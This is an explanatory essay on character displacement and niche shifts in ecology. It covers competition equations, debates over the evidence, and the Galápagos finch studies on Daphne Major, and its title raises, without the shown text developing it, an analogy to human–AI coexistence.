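# Character displacement and niche shifts: how competitors come to coexist, and whether humans could do so with AI

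## Niches, competition and the condition for coexistence

Character displacement occurs when competition between species causes them to evolve apart in the traits they use to gain resources. If two finch species on one island eat the same seeds, one may evolve a smaller beak and come to eat smaller seeds. Biologists study the process because it is one explanation for how closely related species, with similar bodies and needs, can live in the same place without one driving the other out. Animals can also coexist by learning to feed elsewhere or by growing into a different form when competitors are present. The broader term, niche shift, covers any change in the resources or habitat a population uses, whether evolved, learned or developmental.

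Competition usually has a narrow meaning in this literature. Schluter's (2010) *Resource Competition and Coevolution in Sticklebacks* defines it as the harm one species does to another by consuming and depleting resources that both need. The two species don't have to meet, since a bird that strips a bush of food in the morning competes with one that finds it bare in the afternoon. An observer would see no contest, so biologists have to infer this kind of competition from experiments or careful measurements of food. Other competitors clash openly. LibreTexts' *Interspecific (Two Species) Competition* gives the example of lions, which sometimes steal prey that cheetahs have killed.

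### The basic terms

A niche is the set of resources a population uses and the conditions it lives in. A blackbird pulling worms out of a lawn and a swallow catching flies above it occupy different niches. Ecologists distinguish the fundamental niche, which is what a population could use if it were alone, from the realised niche, which is what it uses among competitors. For example, a small bird's fundamental niche might include a whole garden bird table, but when bigger birds arrive, its realised niche might be only the spilt seed on the ground below.

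Niche overlap is the degree to which two populations use the same resources. A blackbird overlaps heavily with a song thrush hunting worms on the same lawn and hardly at all with a swallow. How closely species are related is a poor guide to how much their niches overlap. The Russian biologist Gause showed this in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), using field notes from his colleague A. N. Formosov. On the Black Sea island of Jorilgatch, Formosov had watched four species of tern nest in a single colony and chase off harriers together, but they fed in different places. The sandwich tern fished the open sea, and the "blackbeak" tern flew inland to the steppe for locusts and lizards. The little tern caught fish in shallow, swampy places, while the common tern plunged for them somewhat further from the shore.

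Two species are in sympatry where they live in the same place, and in allopatry where each lives without the other. Red and grey squirrels that share a wood are in sympatry, while red squirrels on an island that greys have never reached are in allopatry.

Competitive exclusion happens when one competitor disappears because the other keeps their shared resources too low for it to persist. In the standard example, Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism, first apart and then together. Each reached a large population alone, but when they were grown together, *P. aurelia* kept growing well while *P. caudatum* declined to extinction, according to Macmillan's *Competition for a limiting resource*.

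Levis and Pfennig (2018), in *Evolution of Phenotypic Plasticity and Gene Expression during Character Displacement*, illustrate character displacement with a bee and a wasp. When the wasp, the stronger competitor, joins the bee on a flower, the bee moves to another kind of flower. This move alone is a niche shift. It becomes character displacement if bees differ genetically in how readily they leave, and if those that leave face less competition and so come to make up most of the population.

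### The equations

The mathematics of competition starts from one species growing alone. Gause put five *Paramecium caudatum* into a small tube holding half a cubic centimetre of nutritive medium and counted the animals every day for six days. The population levelled off at about 375. From the curve he worked out that in an empty tube each animal would add 2.309 more per day. He treated the tube as a set of places that fill up, so growth at any moment is the number of animals, times the most each could add, times the share of places still open. On the first day, with about 20 animals, almost 95 per cent of the places were vacant and the population was growing by about 44 a day. On the second day there were 137 animals, 63 per cent of the places were free, and the population was growing by 200 a day. By the fourth day, with 369 animals and under 2 per cent of the places vacant, growth had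 dropped to about 14 a day.

A second species fills some of those places too. The Italian mathematician Vito Volterra worked out this case in 1926, and Alfred Lotka analysed it further in 1932, so the equations carry both names. In modern notation they are:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (K₁ − N₁ − α₁₂N₂) / K₁

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (K₂ − N₂ − α₂₁N₁) / K₂

N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of individuals of species 1 and species 2, and dN₁/dt and dN₂/dt are the rates at which those numbers change, in individuals per unit of time t. The two r's are the maximum growth rates, meaning what each individual would add per unit of time with no crowding. K₁ and K₂ are the numbers at which each species would level off by itself. The two alphas are the competition coefficients. α₁₂ is the effect of one individual of species 2 on species 1, measured in individuals of species 1, and α₂₁ is the effect of one individual of species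 1 on species 2. The first number in the subscript is the species that is affected (NIMBioS, *Interspecific Competition*).

A textbook page, Macmillan's *The theory of competition is an extension of logistic growth models*, illustrates the coefficient with rabbits and squirrels. If one squirrel is equivalent to half a rabbit, the effect of a squirrel on rabbits is 0.5 and the effect of a rabbit on squirrels is 2.0. Ten squirrels then take the place of five rabbits.

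The competition coefficient can mislead because it combines niche overlap with each individual's effect on the shared environment. In Gause's account, it is zero when two species occupy different niches and approaches one when they occupy the same niche and use it about equally well. It can far exceed one if each individual of the rival species eats a lot or fouls the medium with its waste. A low coefficient may therefore mean that the rival eats different food, or only that its individuals are small and eat little.

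### When both species persist

Suppose that species 1 has the habitat to itself and has reached its ceiling, K₁, when a few individuals of species 2 arrive. They are too few to affect their own growth, so the bracket in the second equation reduces to K₂ − α₂₁K₁. Species 2 therefore increases if K₂ is greater than α₂₁K₁ and declines if it is smaller. By the same reasoning, species 1 can recover from low numbers when K₁ is greater than α₁₂K₂. If both conditions hold, neither species can push the other out, because each recovers whenever it becomes rare. Chesson, in *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance*, makes this recovery the test of stable coexistence, which populations can pass even if they fluctuate widely.

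To coexist, each species must limit its own growth more than it limits the other's. Each additional individual of species 1 takes up 1/K₁ of the room available to its own species and α₂₁/K₂ of the room available to species 2. If the first fraction is larger, species 1 stops growing while there is still room for species 2.

The University of Sheffield's *Interacting populations 1* sets out the four outcomes that the two conditions allow: both species persist, the first wins, the second wins, or the result depends on the starting numbers. The last case arises when each species holds back the other more than itself. Neither can then establish itself in a habitat that the other has filled, so the species with the head start wins.

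If a habitat has carrying capacities of K₁ = 100 and K₂ = 80, and both competition coefficients are 0.9, species 2 dies out. At its carrying capacity, species 1 has the same effect on species 2 as 0.9 × 100 = 90 extra members of species 2 would, and the habitat can support only 80. Although both coefficients are below one, each individual of species 1 limits species 2 more than it limits its own species, because the carrying capacities differ. It uses 1/100 (1 per cent) of its own species' capacity and 0.9/80 (1.125 per cent) of species 2's.

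Suppose instead that species 2 changes its diet and both coefficients fall to 0.6. A full population of species 1 now fills 60 of species 2's 80 places, leaving room for species 2 to grow. The two populations settle where both growth rates are zero, which is at (100 − 0.6 × 80) / (1 − 0.6²), or about 81, for species 1, and (80 − 0.6 × 100) / (1 − 0.6²), or about 31, for species 2.

| Both competition coefficients | Species 1 settles at | Species 2 settles at |
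|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 86 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 81 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 40 |
| 0.3 | 84 | 55 |
| 0 | 100 | 80 |

At competition coefficients of 0.6, the weaker species, species 2, survives, but its population falls from 80 to 31. To keep half its original population, it would have to lower the coefficients to 0.5, and it recovers all 80 individuals only if the two species stop competing completely. A small change of diet that leaves the coefficients between 0.8 and 0.9 only slows its extinction.

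The example also assumes that the diet change leaves K₂ at 80, which is generous, because the new food may be scarcer or harder to handle than the old. If the switch cut K₂ to 70, species 2 would settle at about 16, and if it cut K₂ to 60, species 2 would disappear, since species 1 would again fill every place. Levis and Pfennig also describe character displacement as a time-limited process, in which a population that diverges too slowly risks extinction.

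Chesson separates the condition into two quantities that the coefficients combine. One is overlap in resource use, ρ (rho), which runs from 0 for none to 1 for complete. The other is a species' average fitness, κ (kappa), which measures how well suited it is to the place. He calculates κ by taking the resources the species can harvest, subtracting what it needs to maintain itself, and dividing the result by how sharply its growth responds to changes in supply. Two species coexist when the ratio of their fitnesses, κ₁/κ₂, lies between ρ and 1/ρ. If the overlap is two-thirds, for example, a species has to be more than one and a half times as fit as its rival to exclude it.

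In the example, the fitness ratio is 100/80, or 1.25, and the overlap equals the shared coefficient. An overlap of 0.9 puts the upper limit on the ratio at 1.11, so species 2 dies out, but an overlap of 0.6 raises the limit to 1.67 and species 2 survives. A worksheet from Maplesoft, a maker of mathematical software, gives the same rule in terms of ceilings. When the coefficients are equal, the species can coexist only if the ratio of their ceilings lies between α and 1/α.

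A species at risk of exclusion can therefore improve its chances by closing the gap in fitness or by reducing the overlap. Chesson's review *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* calls the first kind of mechanism equalizing and the second stabilizing, and holds that stable coexistence requires the second. The formula shows why. When overlap is complete, ρ and 1/ρ are both 1, so a species with even slightly lower fitness is excluded. Niche shifts, including those that evolve, matter because they can lower ρ.

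### Where the idea came from

Charles Darwin argued for divergence in nature by analogy with animal breeding. In *On the Origin of Species*, he observed that pigeon fanciers prefer extremes and breed from the birds with the longest or shortest beaks. Similarly, some horse breeders want speed and others want bulk. Over generations, the extremes move apart and the animals in between disappear. He thought a similar process occurred in nature, because the more varied a species' descendants are, the better they can seize on "many and widely diversified places in the polity of nature", and so increase in number. In the 1872 edition, he added that it was a long time before he saw how the principle applied in nature, an aside absent from the 1869 edition, according to the texts on Darwin Online. Rice and Pfennig (2007), in *Character displacement*, treat Darwin's "divergence of character" and the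 modern term "character displacement" as names for the same thing.

Evidence from the wild came much later. In the 1930s, according to the biographical entry *Lack, David Lambert*, naturalists commonly thought that minor differences between similar species were not adaptive. David Lack, an English ornithologist, spent part of a leave of absence in 1938–1939 studying the Galápagos finches, including five months with museum collections in the United States. In his book *Darwin's Finches* (1947), he compared beaks on islands that two species shared with beaks on islands where only one of them lived.

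The small ground finch, *Geospiza fuliginosa*, and the medium ground finch, *G. fortis*, gave the clearest contrast. Each lived without the other on one island, *fortis* on Daphne and *fuliginosa* on Crossman, and the beaks of these two populations were much alike. On islands where both species lived, their beaks differed clearly. A finch's beak size is related to the size and hardness of the seeds it can eat, so Lack proposed that competition for seeds had exaggerated the difference on shared islands, while each species living alone had converged on a beak suited to a similar range of seeds. Schluter and Grant (1984), in *Determinants of Morphological Patterns in Communities of Darwin's Finches*, credit him with the influential conclusions that much of the variation in the finches' bodies was adaptive, particularly to diet, and that differences between species were often a consequence of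 competition for food.

The term "character displacement" comes from *Character displacement*, a paper by two American entomologists, Brown and Wilson (1956), about pairs of closely related species whose ranges partly overlap. Where one species lives alone, it resembles the other, sometimes so closely that the two are hard to tell apart, but where their ranges overlap, they are easy to distinguish. The characters that differ might be of form, ecology, behaviour or physiology, and Brown and Wilson assumed that they had a genetic basis.

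They had defined a geographic pattern, which other causes can also produce. Pfennig and Pfennig (2009), in *Character Displacement*, explain that researchers who study competition for resources therefore generally agreed to reserve the term for the process in which selection to lessen competition drives species apart. Pfennig and Pfennig also recognise a reproductive form, in which mating signals or preferences diverge because species interfere with each other's breeding. The ecological form reduces overlap in resource use by changing beaks, jaws and other traits used to get food.

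## How character displacement is recognised, and how common it is

Biologists have rarely watched two species meet and evolve apart. When they find two finches with different beaks on one island, both species have usually lived there for a long time, and biologists have to infer why the beaks differ. They mostly look for two patterns that character displacement can leave behind.

In the better-known pattern, described by Brown and Wilson, two species differ more in sympatry than in allopatry. Goldberg and Lande (2006), in *Ecological and Reproductive Character Displacement on an Environmental Gradient*, call this the classic pattern and suggest that it is popular because a researcher needs only two species to look for it. The other pattern involves a whole community. If five seed-eating birds share an island and competition has pushed each away from its neighbours, their beak sizes should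 be spread out, with no two close together. Ecologists call this pattern trait overdispersion, or community-wide character displacement.

Researchers who reserve the term for the process differ on what it covers. *Ecological Character Displacement and Speciation in Sticklebacks* (Schluter and McPhail, 1992) includes competition that maintains existing differences as well as competition that creates new ones. The title of a 2017 comment in the *Biological Journal of the Linnean Society*, *Character displacement is a pattern*, returns to Brown and Wilson's sense of the term.

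### Other causes of the same patterns

Chance alone will often produce the classic pattern. Suppose the beaks of two species vary from place to place for unconnected reasons. If a biologist measures both species at one shared site, and each at one site where it lives alone, the beaks will differ more at the shared site about half the time.

Ecological sorting can produce the pattern without either species evolving after they meet. For example, birds might colonise an archipelago from a mainland where beak sizes already vary widely. When two species with similar beaks land on the same island, one excludes the other, so the species that end up sharing islands have different beaks. The evolutionary biologist Jonathan Losos ran into this problem with the *Anolis* lizards of the Lesser Antilles, according to Quanta Magazine's *Does Competition Drive Diversity of Species?* Islands in both the north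 and the south of the chain hold one smaller and one larger species. Losos found strong evidence of character displacement in the north, but in the south the lizards probably already differed in size when they arrived.

Competition plays a part in sorting too, because it removes species that are too alike, as a commenter pointed out under *Why pattern based hypotheses fail* (2013), a post on an ecology blog. But the distinction still matters for a species that meets a stronger rival. If character displacement is common, such a species can often change enough to stay, whereas if most of the pattern comes from sorting, the species that stay are mostly those that were already different.

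Places also differ in food and climate. An island big enough for two finch species probably grows more kinds of seed than an islet that holds one, and this may explain why the beaks differ between them.

Some differences come from phenotypic plasticity rather than genes. A fish that grows up crushing snails, for example, may develop heavier jaws than a sibling raised on plankton. If a competitor has eaten the plankton, a whole population could have heavy jaws within a generation. The fish would have shifted their niche, and may well have escaped the competition, without evolving.

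Predators can drive species apart even when there is plenty of food. When two insect species live in the same bush, they support more of the birds that eat them both, so each species harms the other without taking its food. Ecologists call this apparent competition. Insects that move to another bush survive better, and the two species diverge as they would if leaves were scarce. One competitor may also eat the other, and the smaller species may then live in different places to avoid being eaten.

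Finally, related species may fight over territory or try to mate with each other. If hybrids die or are infertile, selection favours individuals that are easy to tell apart from the other species. Traits such as size can affect both feeding and the choice of a mate, so a difference in size alone doesn't show whether selection acted on feeding or on mating.

### The rock nuthatches

Brown and Wilson's main example was a pair of small grey birds that live on cliffs and rocky slopes. The western rock nuthatch, *Sitta neumayer*, ranges from the Balkans to Iran, and the eastern rock nuthatch, *S. tephronota*, from eastern Turkey to Central Asia. In 1951, the ornithologist Charles Vaurie had described how alike they look where each lives alone. In Iran, where their ranges overlap, the eastern species has a larger bill and a bold dark stripe through the eye, while the western species has a smaller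 bill and a fainter stripe.

The example has remained in textbooks. *Character displacement in Sitta nuthatches* (Carr, 2005) reproduces a teaching diagram that plots bill sizes at thirteen sites. The two species have similar bills at the two sites where only one lives and the six where only the other does, but their bill sizes don't overlap at the five sites they share. Carr offers competition for seeds as "one hypothesis" for the difference.

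Peter Grant had re-examined the nuthatches in 1975 and found that their bills vary gradually across each species' range. He argued that the trends outside the zone of overlap could largely predict the difference inside it. To use invented numbers, suppose that the western species' bill shortens steadily from 25 mm in the Balkans to 23 mm in Iran, and that the eastern species' bill lengthens steadily from 25 mm in Central Asia to 27 mm in Iran. The two differ by 4 mm where they meet and not at all at the far ends of their ranges, which is the classic pattern of character displacement. But both trends begin hundreds of kilometres before the birds meet, so something other than the competitor must be causing them there, and it may well be causing the difference in Iran too.

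Even if the eye stripe diverged because the two species met, it would probably be a case of reproductive rather than ecological character displacement, because a stripe is more plausibly a signal to other birds than a tool for feeding.

Nobody showed that the two nuthatches divide up their food until sixty years after Brown and Wilson's paper, when Mohammadi, Kaboli and colleagues (2016) examined the gut contents of birds from a contact zone in Iran for *Trophic niche partitioning between two Rock Nuthatches*. The diets overlapped considerably overall, with both species eating mostly beetles and bugs, along with wild almonds and legume seeds. However, the larger eastern species could crack larger and harder seeds, and it took larger beetles and bugs, so there was little overlap in the size of the most common insects. The study links body size to diet, but it can't show that competition caused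 the difference in size, because any large nuthatch would probably eat larger beetles than a small one, even if the two had never met.

Gradual change across a landscape can also hide real character displacement. Goldberg and Lande modelled two species living along an environmental gradient, where the best size for a trait changes steadily. Suppose the best beak length rises from 10 mm in the west to 20 mm in the east, and the species meet in the middle, where it is 15 mm. Competition pushes the western species down to 14 mm there and the eastern species up to 16 mm. They now differ by 2 mm where they live together and by 10 mm at the opposite ends of their ranges. A researcher looking for the classic pattern, in which species differ more where they live together than where they live apart, would find the reverse and discard the case.

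This could happen often, because in Goldberg and Lande's model of competition for food, two species spread across continuous land keep a stable border only if there is an environmental gradient. The continental pairs that biologists can study, which live together in some places and apart in others, may therefore be the ones that don't show the classic pattern. On islands, the sea separates populations without a gradient, which may be one reason so many famous examples come from archipelagos. Goldberg and Lande recommend sampling many sites and comparing each species' trend inside the overlap zone with its trend outside, but their literature survey found that studies often lacked the data to do so.

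### The argument over chance

For about two decades after 1956, few researchers worried about these alternatives. "Just about everyone saw it everywhere," Losos told Quanta Magazine. Researchers put any difference between coexisting species down to competition. In 1959 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson encouraged the search for such differences by noting that when two related animals live together, the feeding parts of the larger are often about 1.3 times as long as those of the smaller. Others soon reported the same ratio in many groups of animals. In 1977 Henry Horn and Robert May pointed out that sets of recorders, frying pans and children's bicycles also showed this ratio.

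The first sustained criticism came from Donald Strong, Lee Ann Szyska and Daniel Simberloff in 1979. They asked what bird communities would look like if competition had no effect on which species lived together. To find out, they used a null model, which calculates what to expect when the process under study is absent. For an island with four species of a family, for example, they drew four species at random from those that might have colonised it, calculated the ratio between each bill size and the next, and repeated the draw many times. They did this for the Tres Marías Islands off Mexico, the Channel Islands off California and the Galápagos, and found that the real communities mostly resembled the random ones.

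In 1981 Simberloff and William Boecklen statistically tested published claims about size ratios, and most of the claims failed because sizes can easily look evenly spaced by chance. Three species, for example, are too few to distinguish regular spacing from luck. Suppose their bills measure 10, 13 and 16.9 mm, so that each is 1.3 times as long as the one below. If the smallest and largest stay fixed and the middle one is placed at random between them, on a scale where equal ratios take up equal distances, both ratios will be at least 1.2 about 30 per cent of the time.

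Defenders answered that the null models were also flawed. Robert Colwell and David Winkler argued in 1984 that a list of available colonists is already a product of competition, since species that lost everywhere are no longer on it. Random draws from that list will contain some of the spacing that competition produced, so a real island will not stand out from them. Colwell and Winkler called this the Narcissus effect, and showed it with computer-generated faunas in which they knew how strongly species had competed. Many islands also have no more than three species, and if that is too few to establish even spacing, it is also too few to rule it out.

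In 1980 Joseph Connell, an American ecologist known for his classic experiments on barnacles, raised a different objection. Species that divide up their food often show no sign of competing today, and some ecologists took this as proof that competition had once driven them apart so completely that it ended. Connell called this invoking "the ghost of competition past". It made the hypothesis impossible to disprove, because species that differed counted as evidence of character displacement whether or not they still competed. *Why pattern based hypotheses fail* makes the same criticism. Connell thought it more likely that most such species had evolved their differences separately and then met. Two species evolve in response to each other only if they live together consistently for many generations. He doubted that this happened often in communities with many species, and he asked for field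 experiments.

### The six criteria

The subject recovered when researchers adopted stricter tests. In 1992, Schluter and McPhail compiled six of these from earlier proposals by Grant, Wallace Arthur and others, and their list became the standard.

1. Chance must be an unlikely explanation. The researcher works out how often so large a difference would arise if the species had no effect on each other. One shared island is seldom enough, whereas the same divergence on several separate islands is hard to put down to luck.
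2. The difference must be at least partly genetic. The usual way to find out is to raise young from both populations on the same food in the same conditions. If the difference disappears, it was plastic.
3. The species must have changed, and not merely failed to coexist where they were similar. Family trees and fossils can help to show this. So can extreme forms: if the populations in sympatry have larger or smaller beaks than any in allopatry, sorting among existing forms can't account for them.
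4. The trait must affect which resources the animal uses. Gut contents and feeding trials supply the evidence, as they eventually did for the nuthatches.
5. The places where the species live together and apart must be similar in food, climate and anything else that could affect the trait. Schluter and McPhail put Grant's objection to the nuthatches here, as a rule that trends outside the overlap zone should not predict the difference within it.
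6. Independent evidence must show that similar individuals really do compete for food. A researcher might put them in the same enclosure and measure whether each grows more slowly than it does with a less similar neighbour.

No single observation satisfies all six criteria. Breeding animals in captivity, reconstructing a family tree and measuring the food supply in a dozen lakes are separate projects that often need different specialists. In 1992, Schluter and McPhail judged that three-spined sticklebacks, the small lake fish that later became a leading example, met four of the criteria. They had yet to show that the lakes with one species offered much the same food as those with two, or that similar fish competed.

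Those points have remained the hardest to prove, and researchers have often argued for competition indirectly. *Ecological character displacement in the face of gene flow*, for example, concerns two European nightingales whose bills differ more where their ranges meet. The evidence for competition is that the two species need very similar habitat, defend territories against each other and respond aggressively to recordings of each other's songs. The overlap zone is also slowly moving south-west into the range of the smaller species, which responds less often to its rival's song and has partly shifted its habitat. This evidence fits competition for food but doesn't include measurements of food, and males might also fight because they mistake each other for rivals over females.

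### Counting the cases

In 2000 Schluter reviewed the evidence, found about sixty published cases among closely related species, and judged that support for them ranged from weak to very strong. Tamar Dayan published another broad review in 2005 with Simberloff, who had led the null-model attacks a quarter of a century earlier. But this review, like Schluter's, at least partly supported character displacement, and textbooks and papers again began to treat it as a major cause of diversity.

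Stuart and Losos (2013), in *Ecological character displacement*, thought that the evidence for character displacement was weaker than its reputation suggested. They took the cases from both reviews, added more recent ones and scored all 144 against the six criteria. On average, a case met 3.3 of them. Researchers had demonstrated competition between the species in only 17 per cent of cases, and similar environments in 41 per cent. Stuart and Losos accepted nine cases (6 per cent) as strong examples that had ruled out the alternatives, though Germain et al. (2018), in *Moving character displacement beyond characters*, put the share that met all six criteria at 5 per cent.

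A missing criterion often means only that nobody has done the work, though people sometimes cite these figures as if 94 per cent of the cases had turned out to be false. Even if every case were genuine, patchy research would leave few that met all six criteria. The cases met an average of 3.3 criteria out of 6, or about 55 per cent. If each criterion had that chance of being met, independently of the others, just under 3 per cent of cases (0.55⁶) would meet all six, which is about four of the 144. The actual number is nine, presumably because researchers have studied a few favourite animals repeatedly.

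A commenter on *Why pattern based hypotheses fail* mocked the method with an imaginary review of thirty experiments on falling bodies. Only three find that a feather falls as fast as an iron ball, because the other twenty-seven were done in air, and the reviewer concludes that Galileo has almost no support. The blogger replied that weak support did not prove that character displacement was rare, and that it was probably important but more limited than its keenest supporters had suggested.

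David and Karin Pfennig, two of those supporters, have argued that applying the criteria rigidly is also misleading, because some of them will reject real cases. If two species have diverged so far that they no longer share food, an experiment on them as they are now will find no competition, even though competition separated them. This is Connell's ghost again, but where some populations are still similar, a researcher can test whether those compete. The requirement for a genetic difference can also exclude species at an early stage, when a flexible change of diet has begun to separate them and selection has not had time to act on it.

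Competition has still been demonstrated in only one case in six. The other five could have explanations such as predators, mating or local food, so counting them all as character displacement would be guesswork. Even so, Losos told Quanta Magazine the year after the review, "I am convinced that character displacement is a common phenomena." He and Stuart wanted complete case studies rather than more incomplete ones. They particularly hoped for field experiments, since evolutionary change had turned out to be fast enough to watch. Peter and Rosemary Grant had already recorded one such change among Darwin's finches on the island of Daphne Major.

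### Comparisons across many species

Case studies can show that character displacement happens, but they are a poor way to measure how often it does. Another approach is to compare species that live together with species that live apart across a large group, whether or not anyone suspects displacement in it.

Joseph Tobias and colleagues did this in 2014 for the ovenbirds, a large family of insect-eating birds found mainly in South America. Some have long, curved bills for probing bark, and others have short, straight ones. They assembled measurements, song recordings, ranges and a detailed family tree for 350 lineages. For each lineage, they identified the closest relative in the same area and the closest elsewhere. As expected, lineages differed more from the relatives they lived alongside than from those elsewhere.

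Tobias suspected that age explained this. New species usually form in isolation, and their ranges take time to spread and overlap. The closest relatives that shared an area had split about 10 million years ago on average, and those that lived apart only about 4 million years ago. If beaks drifted apart by half a millimetre every million years for reasons unrelated to competition, the pairs living together would differ by 5 mm and the others by 2 mm. When the researchers allowed for age, the extra difference between birds that lived together disappeared.

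The songs of ovenbirds with overlapping ranges had changed in the opposite direction and tended to be more alike. Tobias's explanation is that the birds sing to keep others off their territory, and a song that two species understand keeps off more of them. If he is right, competition can make species converge, and anyone who looks only for divergence will miss this effect.

Other biologists accepted that the study was large, but some questioned how widely its conclusions applied. David Pfennig objected that the team had mostly measured body parts, such as beaks and legs, and that the birds might have diverged in behaviour instead, for example by feeding at different times of day. Jason Weir, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Toronto, said the study showed only that there was no strong signal in this group. He agreed, though, that many earlier examples were "invalid without a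 time component".

Weir later added that component himself. In *Character displacement drives trait divergence in a continental fauna* (2021), he and Sean Anderson compared bill shape in 207 pairs of closely related land birds from 30 families in the Americas. They modelled the rival explanations separately. If bills diverge only with time, a pair's age should account for the difference whether or not the two species live together. Under sorting, species diverge in isolation, and only the most different pairs come to overlap. Under character displacement, species diverge further after they meet. The models with character displacement fitted the data far better than the others.

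Anderson and Weir's result is the strongest evidence so far that displacement is widespread. It comes from a continent, and the signal was strongest in the tropics, where there are more species than anywhere else. Tobias, by contrast, had suggested that displacement might matter most on islands, where a species pushed aside is more likely to find food that no other species is using. Weir had made a similar point about the ovenbirds, saying that continents offered "less evolutionary wiggle room".

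A second study by the same pair, published in *Science* in 2022, makes sorting less likely as a general explanation. Sorting requires species that have already become different in isolation, and these appear to be uncommon. The pair examined birds, mammals and amphibians whose closest relatives lived elsewhere. Few showed the differences expected if each had adapted to its own way of life, and most seemed to have evolved under similar pressures.

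Nobody has fully reconciled these findings with the ovenbird results. The studies used different birds, measurements and statistics, and a single family can be an exception. A good fit to a model is also indirect evidence. Anderson and Weir inferred that the species had affected each other after meeting, but their data can't show that the birds were short of food, and bills could also have diverged because of costly fights or failed matings. The comparisons suggest that living alongside a relative often makes birds' bills evolve apart, but how much of that is due to competition for food remains unclear. Peter Grant estimated in 2014 that character displacement "may be fairly common", though far from universal and generally small.

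The size of the effect matters as much as its frequency. In the previous section's worked example, the weaker species died out unless its competition coefficient fell below 0.8. A change of a few per cent in beak size may be easy to detect in museum specimens but barely change the overlap in diet.

### The missing cases

Publication bias is one reason character displacement looks more common than it is. Biologists who find no sign that two species differ more where they meet may move on to another project without publishing. Suppose that a hundred teams each study a pair of species that have had no effect on each other, and that each team uses the usual statistical threshold of 5 per cent. About five will find a significant difference by chance. If only those five publish, the journals will contain five apparent cases of character displacement and none of the negative results. The cases that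 Stuart and Losos scored had all been published, so their figures can't be read as the share of species in nature that have diverged. Comparisons such as those of the ovenbirds are less affected by this bias because they include the pairs that didn't diverge.

The other bias would remain even if every result were published. When one species has driven out another, there is no longer a pair to measure. On Tenerife, for instance, two species of chaffinch live side by side, and Grant found no overlap between their bills, as we might expect if they had come to share out the seeds. But the island once had a third finch, a greenfinch known only from its bones. *Disentangling Ancient Interactions* describes its bill as midway between those of the two chaffinches, with a height that overlapped one of them. Its extinction may have had nothing to do with competition, but the gap between the living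 birds' bills still gives a false idea of the community they evolved in.

Looking only at pairs that coexist today can greatly overstate how often competitors diverge in time to survive together. Suppose that a hundred pairs of species meet. Twenty are already different enough to coexist. Of the eighty that are too similar, ten evolve apart in time, and in the other seventy one of the two species dies out. A biologist who arrives later finds thirty pairs living together and correctly concludes that character displacement explains a third of them. Yet only one in eight of the pairs that needed to diverge did so.

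The true proportions are unknown, because exclusion usually leaves no trace. Most lakes in the region Schluter and McPhail studied hold a single kind of stickleback. They noted that some of these lakes might once have held two kinds and lost one to competition, interbreeding or bad luck, and that the geological record was not detailed enough to distinguish those lakes from ones that only one kind ever settled.

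## Darwin's finches on Daphne Major

Daphne Major is a small, undisturbed island in the Galápagos, about a third of a square kilometre. Peter and Rosemary Grant studied its finches from 1973 to 2012. They and their colleagues caught birds in nets, measured their beaks and put coloured rings on their legs. According to Uppsala University's *Genome study reveals 30 years of Darwin's finch evolution* (2023), they tracked nearly every finch on the island. After a bad year, they therefore knew which birds had died and how big their beaks had been.

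The medium ground finch weighs about 18 grams, and the small ground finch about 12. The small ground finch was almost absent from Daphne, and Lack had attributed the unusually small size of Daphne's medium ground finches to that absence. Biologists call such a change character release, the reverse of character displacement.

Boag and Grant (1984), in *The classical case of character release*, compared Lack's explanation with three others. They thought random genetic change was unlikely, because Daphne was not isolated enough and selection there was too strong. The other explanations each seemed partly right. Medium finches sometimes bred with small ground finches from other islands. They also adapted to the local seeds, with larger birds doing better in dry years and smaller ones in wet years. There was also some evidence for Lack's explanation, release from competition.

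Boag and Grant found indirect evidence that the medium finches competed with the cactus finch, which weighs about 20 grams. But the cactus finch didn't eat the large seeds that determined which medium finches survived the island's droughts.

### The drought of 1977

Those seeds come from *Tribulus cistoides*, a plant whose fruits break into woody cases about 8 millimetres long. A finch has to crack or tear a case open to reach the seeds inside. Medium finches prefer small seeds when there are plenty, and the birds with the smallest beaks never attempt *Tribulus*.

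In 1977 only 24 millimetres of rain fell and the finches didn't breed. As small seeds ran out, the medium finches turned to *Tribulus*, which rose from 17 per cent of their recorded meals early in the year to 30 per cent in June. Most of the finches died, and those with small beaks died in the greatest numbers.

Biologists measure this kind of change with the selection differential, which is a trait's average among the survivors minus its average in the whole population before selection. They usually express it in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individuals vary. Grant and Grant (2006), in *Evolution of Character Displacement in Darwin's Finches*, give the 1977 differentials for overall beak size as +0.80 for males and +0.74 for females. If beak sizes followed a bell curve, the average surviving male had a larger beak than almost four-fifths of the males alive before the drought.

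Over the following years, the birds gradually returned to their earlier average size. Heavy rains in 1982–1983 contributed by leaving the island with many small seeds and few large ones, which led to a weaker episode of selection for small beaks.

### The arrival of the large ground finch

The same rains helped the large ground finch, a new competitor weighing about 30 grams, to settle on Daphne. A few had visited in dry seasons since 1973 without breeding, but in late 1982 three males and two females stayed and bred as the rains began. Their numbers grew slowly at first, partly because the wet 1980s suited birds that ate small seeds, as National Geographic's *A Career Among The Finches* explains. The population never exceeded 13 pairs before 1997. Two good breeding periods and further immigration then raised it to about 354 birds in 2003.

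*Tribulus* made up between 69 and 82 per cent of the large finches' recorded meals. Large finches could drive medium finches away from the plants and were much better at opening the seed cases. Even medium finches with large beaks took three times as long, on average, as large finches to get at a seed.

Slow handling matters most when food is scarce. Suppose the seeds in one *Tribulus* case give a finch enough energy for 60 seconds of foraging. A large finch that opens a case in 10 seconds can spend up to 50 seconds looking for it and still break even, while a medium finch that takes 30 seconds to open it can spend only 30 seconds looking. If cases take 40 seconds to find, the large finch can live on them and the medium finch can't. These figures are invented, and they ignore the medium finch's lower energy needs, which would narrow the gap. But Grant and Grant argued that large finches could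 thin out *Tribulus* until a medium finch used more energy feeding on it than it gained.

A large finch also eats enough *Tribulus* in a day to feed two medium finches. If both species ate nothing else and did not fight over feeding sites, the large finch's competition coefficient on the medium finch would be about 2. The true coefficient must have been much lower in ordinary years, because small seeds made up nearly four-fifths of the medium finches' meals. The medium finches with the largest beaks, the kind that had survived in 1977, were the most exposed to the newcomer because they relied most on *Tribulus* when other food ran short.

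### The drought of 2003–2005

For two decades, the large finches were too few to have more than a mild effect. Then only 16 millimetres of rain fell in 2003 and 25 millimetres in 2004, and neither species bred in either year. At the start of 2004, Daphne had about 150 large finches and 235 medium finches. Because a large finch weighs nearly twice as much, the two populations had about the same total weight.

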